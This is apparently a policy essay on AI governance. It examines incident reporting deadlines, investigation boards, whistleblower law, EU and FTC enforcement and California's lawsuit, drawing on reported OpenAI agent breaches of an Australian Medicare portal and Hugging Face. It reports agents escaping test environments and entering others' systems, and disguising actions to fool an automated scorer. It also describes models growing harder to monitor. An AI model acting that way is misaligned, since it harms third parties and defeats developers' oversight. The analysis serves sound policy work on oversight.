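| 18 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has documented the breach internally | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 93 |
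| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |

Most of these dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI had emailed its notice to an address where members of the public report security problems. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before that email, but that the government had not yet received formal notice of the breach.

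Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. That could justify a delay of a few days, but OpenAI waited at least 29 days after learning of the breach. It had contacted Hugging Face, which had already gone public, within two days of its own alert. An agency that doesn't know about a breach needs notice more urgently, because it can't fix a weakness it hasn't found.

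The government caused some of the later delay. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after it arrived in the agency's inbox. The agency's security chief also told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

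Parliament questioned the company in public, which the laws on incident reporting don't provide for. Kwon apologised and said that it was better to inform people even with partial information. Altman declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). The internal messages became public in November because Senator Fatima Payman had requested them. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and Head Topics reported that OpenAI was not expected to face any penalty.

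### Which rule would have caught it

If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August and all three sets of deadlines had applied, it would have had to report the breach by 15 August under New York's 72-hour deadline, by 17 August under the EU Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, and by 27 August under California's 15-day deadline. Even New York's deadline would have cut the total delay only from 84 days to 58, because most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the breach.

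But probably none of the three would have applied. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and no public account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI to escape its monitoring, so the breach doesn't appear to fit any of the four categories that the two states use. New York's law was also not yet in force. The EU rules were poorly suited to an unreleased model's breach of an Australian website, especially as the Australian agency rated the impact low. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach to California, the report might not have reached Australia, because SB 53 lists only American bodies that officials may forward reports to.

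It is less clear whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported. Agents disguised some of their actions, but where METR could read their reasons, the aim was to fool an automated scorer, not people. A company's lawyers could argue that this was not deception of the developer, or that it did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The best-known AI incident of the year may therefore have fallen outside the reporting law of the developer's home state. In September, California's governor asked for options that included a wider definition.

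Australia's planned rule would fit better. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of the 18 recommendations that the government accepted on 10 November, to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". It expressly includes misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, with no minimum number of deaths. The government has not settled the deadline, and it released only the recommendations, not the review behind them.

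Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. This makes sense when the victim might never find out, because a company would otherwise risk little by staying silent. A short deadline needn't force companies to guess at the facts, since California and New York already let developers amend a report when they learn more. In a first notice, a company could simply tell the owner that an agent had entered the system and give them a way to check. The bigger problem with a broad rule is that an office that received every minor case might overlook the serious ones. OpenAI alone had more than 100 organisations to notify. Developers could send victims a prompt notice in every case but send regulators a full report only on the more dangerous cases, including near misses.

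### Investigators who don't need an invitation

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, so the airline doesn't choose its own investigator. The board can subpoena records and witnesses, and the airline must notify it immediately and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. Engineers from the airline and the manufacturer take part because they know the aircraft, but the board decides the probable cause and publishes it. The board's purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and courts may not use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

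A similar board for AI could have examined the events in May, the training data and OpenAI's repairs whether or not OpenAI agreed. It could also have criticised the company without worrying about losing future access. But a duty to preserve evidence might not have saved the messages OpenAI wiped in early July, because the company did not yet realise what they meant.

The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR proposed independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, the access METR wanted included running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. At OpenAI, METR could interview staff and read most of the transcripts, but it could not run the main model or search the training data. METR also suggested starting with narrower investigations that could publish basic facts sooner.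 That approach would suit a board that might need a year to find a root cause.

Australia's Cyber Security Act (Australian Government, 2024) offers a possible starting point. It provides for a Cyber Incident Review Board, with rules on the board's independence and on information it requests or requires. Such a board could examine a breach like the one at Medicare, but it would need a wider remit to study a model that deceived its developer without attacking anyone's computers.

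An AI board would also have difficulties that aviation investigators don't. The AI agents that analysed transcripts for METR's team ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A public board would need its own computing power and models from a company not under investigation. At the rate METR's team used computing over its six days, a two-month investigation would cost about $4 million in computing alone. The board could afford to examine only a few incidents a year, and it should choose them for what they reveal about future danger as well as for the damage done.

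Jurisdiction would be harder still. Under international aviation rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer may take part. No comparable treaty covers AI. An Australian board could examine the Medicare portal's logs, but it would need American cooperation, or OpenAI's consent, to find out why the agent had attacked the portal. If an AI board worked like the NTSB, it couldn't order anyone to follow its recommendations, so a regulator would still have to make the developer act on them.

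## Protecting employees who report problems

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. The letter cites The New York Times. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led the group, did not mention the warnings.

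METR's investigators were unlikely to uncover problems with OpenAI's safeguards, because they had agreed not to assess how well the safeguards had worked. System cards don't help much either, since they describe the tests a company ran. If a manager cancels a test or an executive overrules a warning, the only people who know may be employees whom the company can fire.

### Dangers that break no law

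California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. It protects a worker who reports a factory for dumping waste in a river, because a statute forbids the dumping. But few statutes forbid a company to train a model that its staff can't reliably control. An engineer who reports that danger to the state may not be reporting anything illegal, and in that case the general law would not stop her employer from firing her. The Institute for Law & AI points out that New York's general law also covers reports of dangers to public health and safety, even if only one person might be harmed.

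Under SB 53, any employee may now use the general whistleblower law to report a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework. But such a breach is hard to identify if the framework is vague.

### The exit agreements and the 2024 letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public, and said it had never taken anyone's equity back. Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's nondisclosure agreements. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a US senator wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2024 about allegations that the agreements were illegal and might keep staff from taking safety concerns to regulators.

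In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously for fear of reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). The signatories wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share safety information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They wanted companies to stop using broad confidentiality agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

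Legislators have put some of these protections into law. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making contracts that stop their safety staff from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. It doesn't bar contracts that stop them from criticising the company in public, so it would not by itself have outlawed the non-disparagement promise OpenAI used to ask for.

### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) reserves its special protections for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. Courts may have to decide which reading applies. The bill does not protect contractors, although companies often use them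 for red-teaming. The California State Assembly's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to the bill.

A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as the rules on frameworks, with a threshold of 50 people. An engineer who expects a fault to kill 40 people would fall short of that threshold, though few engineers could make such an estimate.

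The table compares SB 53 with the general law it adds to and with a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| | California's general law | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees | Covered employees | Current and former employees; contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of the law | Breaches of SB 53; specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk | Breaches of the law; failures to respond to substantial dangers |
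| What they must believe | Reasonable cause to suspect a breach | Reasonable cause to suspect a breach or danger | Good faith |
| Who may receive the report | Government and law enforcement; superiors; colleagues with power to investigate | The Attorney General; federal authorities; superiors; other covered employees with power to investigate | Federal authorities, including Congress, among others |

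SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority", and the Institute warns that the term may not include members of Congress. If it doesn't, the law might not protect an employee who took her concerns directly to Casar.

An employee who sues over retaliation has some help with the burden of proof. Suppose an engineer tells the Attorney General that her employer skipped a promised test, and two months later the company fires her, citing poor performance. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. This is fair, because the company holds most of the records of why it acted. A judge can also grant her a temporary order before the trial, and an appeal doesn't suspend it. When deciding whether to grant the order, the judge must consider whether her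 treatment would frighten other staff into silence.

According to the Institute, the state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The threat of a lawsuit matters more, since the employee can win damages and legal fees.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The person who reports gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, which makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. An officer or director accused in a report does not see that report or the response to it.

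But SB 53 doesn't stop a company from trying to work out who made a report. If four people attended the meeting where a manager overruled a warning, there are only four possible sources. The Institute also found that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who is sincere but has weak evidence can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires her.

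### Protection in Washington and Brussels

The federal bill would protect more people and cover more dangers. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) describes it as covering failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law. They could complain to the Department of Labor, and sue in federal court if it didn't act. According to a summary on congress.wiki, the remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

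Republican Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in the Senate in May 2025, with cosponsors from both parties. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no action by June 2026 beyond the bill's referral to a committee, where one of the 23 members had cosponsored it. Outside Congress, 22 groups backed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

The EU's whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act, which people can report anonymously through the AI Office's encrypted channel. The directive covers only breaches of the law, but a developer that ignored a serious danger would often be committing one, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The directive can also protect someone who goes public about an imminent danger, whereas SB 53 does not expressly protect public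 disclosure even in an emergency.

An engineer in San Francisco could send information to the EU's AI Office, but she would risk losing her job. SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities among the recipients it covers, and European law is unlikely to protect her in California.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Some of them had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with him. Constantin identifies him as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.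 About a week later, OpenAI fired all three employees.

OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

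The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said OpenAI gave him only one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, and provided no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes in full. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

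Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to disconnect it. In their open letter, the three wrote that Wang had told an executive when she opened a sensitive email by accident, that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that they were not the source of a press report about OpenAI's harder-to-monitor designs (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

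Nobody outside the dispute has established who is right. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the fired employees mishandled, and METR declined to comment. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The use of disappearing messages proves little, because both a leaker and a careful researcher discussing security problems would want them. Once the messages had disappeared, they also could not be used to clear anyone.

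OpenAI has a good reason not to discuss former employees' conduct in public, but that doesn't explain why it would refuse to tell them in writing what they had done. In 2024, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported the firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher. Aschenbrenner says the company told him explicitly which action it fired him for, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. He considers that reason a pretext, but he could at least dispute it.

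The dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Wang worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The three asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and its November agreements with evaluators set a clearer but restrictive rule by limiting conversations to approved staff. Casar's group asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and requested answers to its questions by 13 November.

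### Whether an evaluator counts

On its text, SB 53 does not protect an employee who tells an outside evaluator about a danger, even if the evaluator has a contract with the developer. An evaluator such as METR is not the Attorney General or a federal authority, it has no authority over OpenAI's staff, and its people don't become a developer's employees by working in the developer's offices. California's general whistleblower law doesn't protect the disclosure either, because it covers only reports to public bodies and to people inside the company.

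Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He had no firm view on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three.

A company can authorise its staff to talk to an evaluator, as OpenAI evidently did with Korbak. That authorisation might help him show that the stated reason for his dismissal was a pretext. But the employer grants the permission and can later claim that he exceeded it.

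The researchers may have a stronger claim based on what they said inside the company. Korbak's superiors are among the recipients SB 53 lists. His warnings about monitoring could qualify if he was a covered employee and had reasonable cause to believe they revealed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A general worry about the direction of research probably wouldn't be enough, but a warning about a particular model might be. If a court found that such a warning had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway, and its public statements fall far short of that.

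California could add contracted evaluators to the list of recipients, at least for facts within their assignment. Bullock's caution makes sense for outside groups in general, since anyone can found a safety organisation, but it applies less to an evaluator that the company has invited in and bound to confidentiality. Evaluators also need protection from retaliation. The Institute notes that SB 53 gives them none, so a developer could end an evaluator's access for going to the Attorney General.

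### Reporting a danger without leaking it

Companies reasonably fear that wider protection would encourage employees to leak commercial secrets and dangerous details. An employee who sold secrets might also claim to be a whistleblower.

Denying protection to employees who disclose trade secrets would be a poor solution, because a trade secret can also be a safety problem. According to The Hans India, the suspected leak at OpenAI concerned "opaque recurrence" in GPT-6 Astra, a feature that could make it harder to monitor how the model processes requests. A regulator mainly needs to know that the feature exists and how it affects monitoring. An employee could explain that without revealing how the feature works, which is what competitors would want to know.

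The law could therefore protect only the disclosure reasonably necessary to show the danger, and only to recipients who can keep the information secret. For instance, an employee could tell a regulator which test records to demand without copying them. The law would protect her for going public only if the danger was imminent or the authorities had failed to act, much as in the EU. Such a law would not protect someone who posted a model's design online to make a point about safety.

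SB 53 already has some of these features. Covered employees' reports are exempt from public-records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing them with other parts of government. From 2027, the Attorney General must produce an anonymized yearly summary. But the Institute found no requirement that the state let whistleblowers report anonymously or keep their identities confidential. It also warned that the Attorney General's office needs specialist expertise to evaluate such reports and has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law.

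## What regulators, courts and boards can do

An employee's report or an auditor's finding matters only if somebody with influence, such as a regulator, a court or the developer's own board, acts on it. These bodies have very different powers. Government testing institutes cannot order a developer to do anything, while the European Commission can act to remove a model from the European market.

### Testing institutes

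The UK's AISI is part of the government's technology department, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Both test frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but they depend on agreements with developers to see a model before its release. The developer can therefore decide which version the testers get and how long they have. The testers can do without an agreement only when anyone can download the model's weights, as with the models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that CAISI critically evaluated in 2025.

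Neither institute can make a developer repair a fault or delay a release. If AISI had had a legal right to finish testing GPT-5.5 before its release, the public would have learned from a government body whether OpenAI's repairs to the safeguards worked.

Engineers may show more to a tester who can't punish them, and AISI has found serious faults under the present arrangement. These are reasons to keep the institutes weak, but a government could still give a separate regulator the power to act on what they find. Britain has no such regulator for frontier AI, so AISI can warn ministers about a dangerous model, but ministers have no AI law under which to stop its release.

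### What the European Commission can order

The Commission gained much stronger powers on 2 August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists powers to demand documents, get access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

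A case normally starts with a request for information, in which the Commission must state its legal basis, what it wants and the deadline. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can fine a company for ignoring the request or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. AISI can evaluate a model only when the developer agrees.

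The Commission can then ask the company to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls these measures requests, but a company that refuses one can be fined. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer its own changes.

These powers are better suited to a product than to a model in internal use. If a developer in San Francisco keeps a dangerous prototype on its own servers, there is nothing on the European market to withdraw. The Commission could still fine the developer for breaking the act, but it would have to show that the act applied to the prototype.

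### How the Commission has used its powers

The first requests went out in late August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, revealed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the summer's break-ins, and the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier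 models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but that the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Even a regulator with the right to request any relevant document needs to know about an incident before it can ask for documents about it.

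The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The article cited anonymous sources, and the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company or restricted any of their models over the incidents.

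The outcome of formal proceedings would probably depend on whether the act covers a model that is still being tested. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules don't apply during testing but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The act's text gives the Commission some support, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from use. OpenAI could answer that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research prototype it had never offered to anyone. If a court accepted that answer, the act would do little to regulate the period in which some of the worst dangers arise.

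The Commission also has few staff for this work. In July it announced an enforcement team of 38, as McNeil reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Pour Demain and other groups have since urged EU leaders to use the Commission's full powers, including fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to pay for checks on the computing power and test results that developers declare. Politics may slow enforcement too, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

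### When a fine deters

SB 53's penalties are far smaller than the EU's, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can seek them, and the state doesn't appear to have collected any yet.

Suppose a developer has annual turnover of $40 billion. The EU's maximum fine would be 3% of that, or $1.2 billion. A single $1 million penalty in California would be 0.0025% of turnover, or about what the company takes in every 13 minutes.

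If the developer can save $20 million by skipping a safeguard that both sets of rules require, managers who care only about money will compare that saving with the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught.

| | EU maximum | SB 53, one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $1.2 billion | $1 million |
| Share of turnover | 3% | 0.0025% |
| Expected fine if the chance of detection is 5% | $60 million | $50,000 |
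| Chance of detection needed to outweigh the $20 million saving | About 1.7% | No chance is high enough |

California's penalty would not deter this developer even if the state caught it every time. The attorney general would have to prove more than 20 separate violations before the penalties exceeded the saving.

The EU's 3% fine is a maximum, so it may deter less than it appears to. If the managers expected to be fined a tenth of that, $120 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed about 17% before the fine outweighed the saving. The Commission learned of some incidents from newspapers, so managers might reasonably expect a skipped safeguard that harmed nobody to go unnoticed. In theory, a bigger fine can make up for a lower chance of detection, but courts and politicians are unlikely to accept an enormous fine for a minor breach. Hiring more inspectors would therefore probably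 do more good than raising the maximum fine.

A court order to suspend a testing programme could also delay a new model by months, which may hurt a developer racing its competitors more than any of these penalties.

### How a safety promise becomes evidence

American authorities can also use older laws against deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and California has an Unfair Competition Law. Neither law mentions AI. Under the FTC's test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

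Suppose a developer's website promises that staff monitor every agent around the clock during testing, and a bank buys the developer's product partly for that reason. Internal records then show that the company stopped monitoring at weekends to save computing power. An authority can use the promise and the records to argue that the company misled its customers, without having to show that an agent harmed anyone or that any law required monitoring.

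Deception law gives voluntary documents some legal force, because a safety framework or system card can become evidence against the company that wrote it. But the enforcing authority also needs the company's internal records, and a vague promise is as hard to disprove under deception law as under SB 53. A company can also openly withdraw a promise before it changes what it does. Anthropic did this with its pledge to pause, so deception law would probably not have held the company to it.

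The FTC confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that it demanded records from the two companies in October 2026. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing material and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The incident records could show whether the companies kept the promises in their marketing material. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency also planned to question top executives and send demands to other AI companies.

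The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law over these incidents. If it did, it generally couldn't fine them for a first deceptive statement. It could seek an order that forbids the practice and requires regular outside assessments, often for many years, and it could pursue penalties if the company broke the order. For a frontier developer, the assessments might matter more than a fine.

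### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its claims under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not under SB 53.

The unfair-competition claim follows the pattern of the monitoring example. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and of letting agents enter other people's systems without permission.

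A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people, so the nuisance claim doesn't depend on a false promise. California argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. States have had mixed results with nuisance claims against whole lines of business. Three former lead paint makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a California case, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. A judge will have to decide whether the risk of future break-ins by AI agents is enough to count as a public nuisance.

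According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", and his office has also described them as cyber incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. The total might include an agent that got past a network restriction and did nothing else. This matters for the nuisance claim because the state must show a danger to the public, not only disorder inside a company.

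California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and restore money or property it acquired unfairly. The state is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled. On that basis, a million misled customers would bring the maximum to $5 billion, so how the court counts violations could matter far more than the amount per violation.

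The dispute over documents shows the limits of a subpoena. Bonta's office served one on OpenAI in September. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports his complaint that the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, his office received much less than METR's three investigators, who were invited in. A lawsuit could get him more, because each side can normally demand evidence from the other, and a judge settles disputes over those demands.

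According to the Associated Press, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had found. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to stronger safeguards, and said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office. The first point may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it doesn't show that the company's public assurances were true. The independent report also provides limited support because it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

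Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court has yet ruled on them.

### The White House Accord

Federal policy relies on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

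- The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls and the monitoring.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

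The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. It doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone must publish the results.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the accord because it can catch a faulty process before anyone is hurt and lets companies change their methods as the technology changes. Cato also sees an advantage in letting companies choose their own auditors without a government licence, but the experience of Gujarat's pollution auditors suggests otherwise. Its better argument is that, because the signatures were public, the FTC could treat a company's signature as a deceptive promise if the company then did nothing. Courts might also come to regard the four layers as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed.

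The accord is too loosely written for the FTC to enforce it well. A signatory that never set up a board committee would clearly have broken its commitment, but one whose committee met for an hour each year could claim to have kept it. The FTC also chooses which cases to bring, and Engadget notes that its chairman sits on the White House's AI task force.

Cato also worries about the opposite danger, that the government will punish companies too freely. Nobody has defined "robust" controls or said whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution. The government could also use tools other than fines, such as the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which Cato describes as a de facto market ban. Clear rules would protect the public and also spare developers arbitrary treatment. The accord leaves room for such rules, since it accepts that turning the four layers into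 law may make sense.

### What a board can decide

A board sees information that outsiders don't, and it can act before a release instead of after an accident. It can require executives to answer its questions and can dismiss those executives, which makes them fully accountable to it in Bovens's terms. But the public can't question the board, and the directors may share the executives' wish to stay ahead of competitors.

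OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop a model. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and under the company's 2025 restructuring terms it can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. Before California cleared the restructuring, it made an internal safety review of each model part of a binding agreement, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The state can therefore ask whether OpenAI has complied with that agreement.

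The committee's power over releases does not cover what happens during research. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype that nobody had proposed to release. To prevent a similar attack, the committee would have to hear about faults in the testing environment while the tests were still running. Yet the leaders handling the problem in early July did not know about the agents' message board, so they could not have told the directors about it. Transluce's right to report its findings directly to the committee should help, at least for the few models it examines.

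Well before the attack, some critics thought the deal was too weak. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 groups asked Bonta to reopen it, citing evidence of governance failures from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Bonta has since sued the Foundation, so the body meant to oversee OpenAI's safety now has to defend the company's record in court.

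Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works more slowly, through its power to choose directors. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, choose some of the board, and the Trust's design lets them choose a majority. They can therefore influence who runs Anthropic but have no general power to block a model. Their most direct role in safety decisions is to approve risk reports that rely mainly on a marginal risk argument, but the board can approve such a report without them. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

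A committee can be useful even if it never publicly stops a model, because executives may delay a risky release when they expect the committee to object. But outsiders can't distinguish such a committee from one that approves everything. Both companies could publish how often their overseers asked for changes, and whether the executives made them, without revealing anything about the models.

### Liability and insurance

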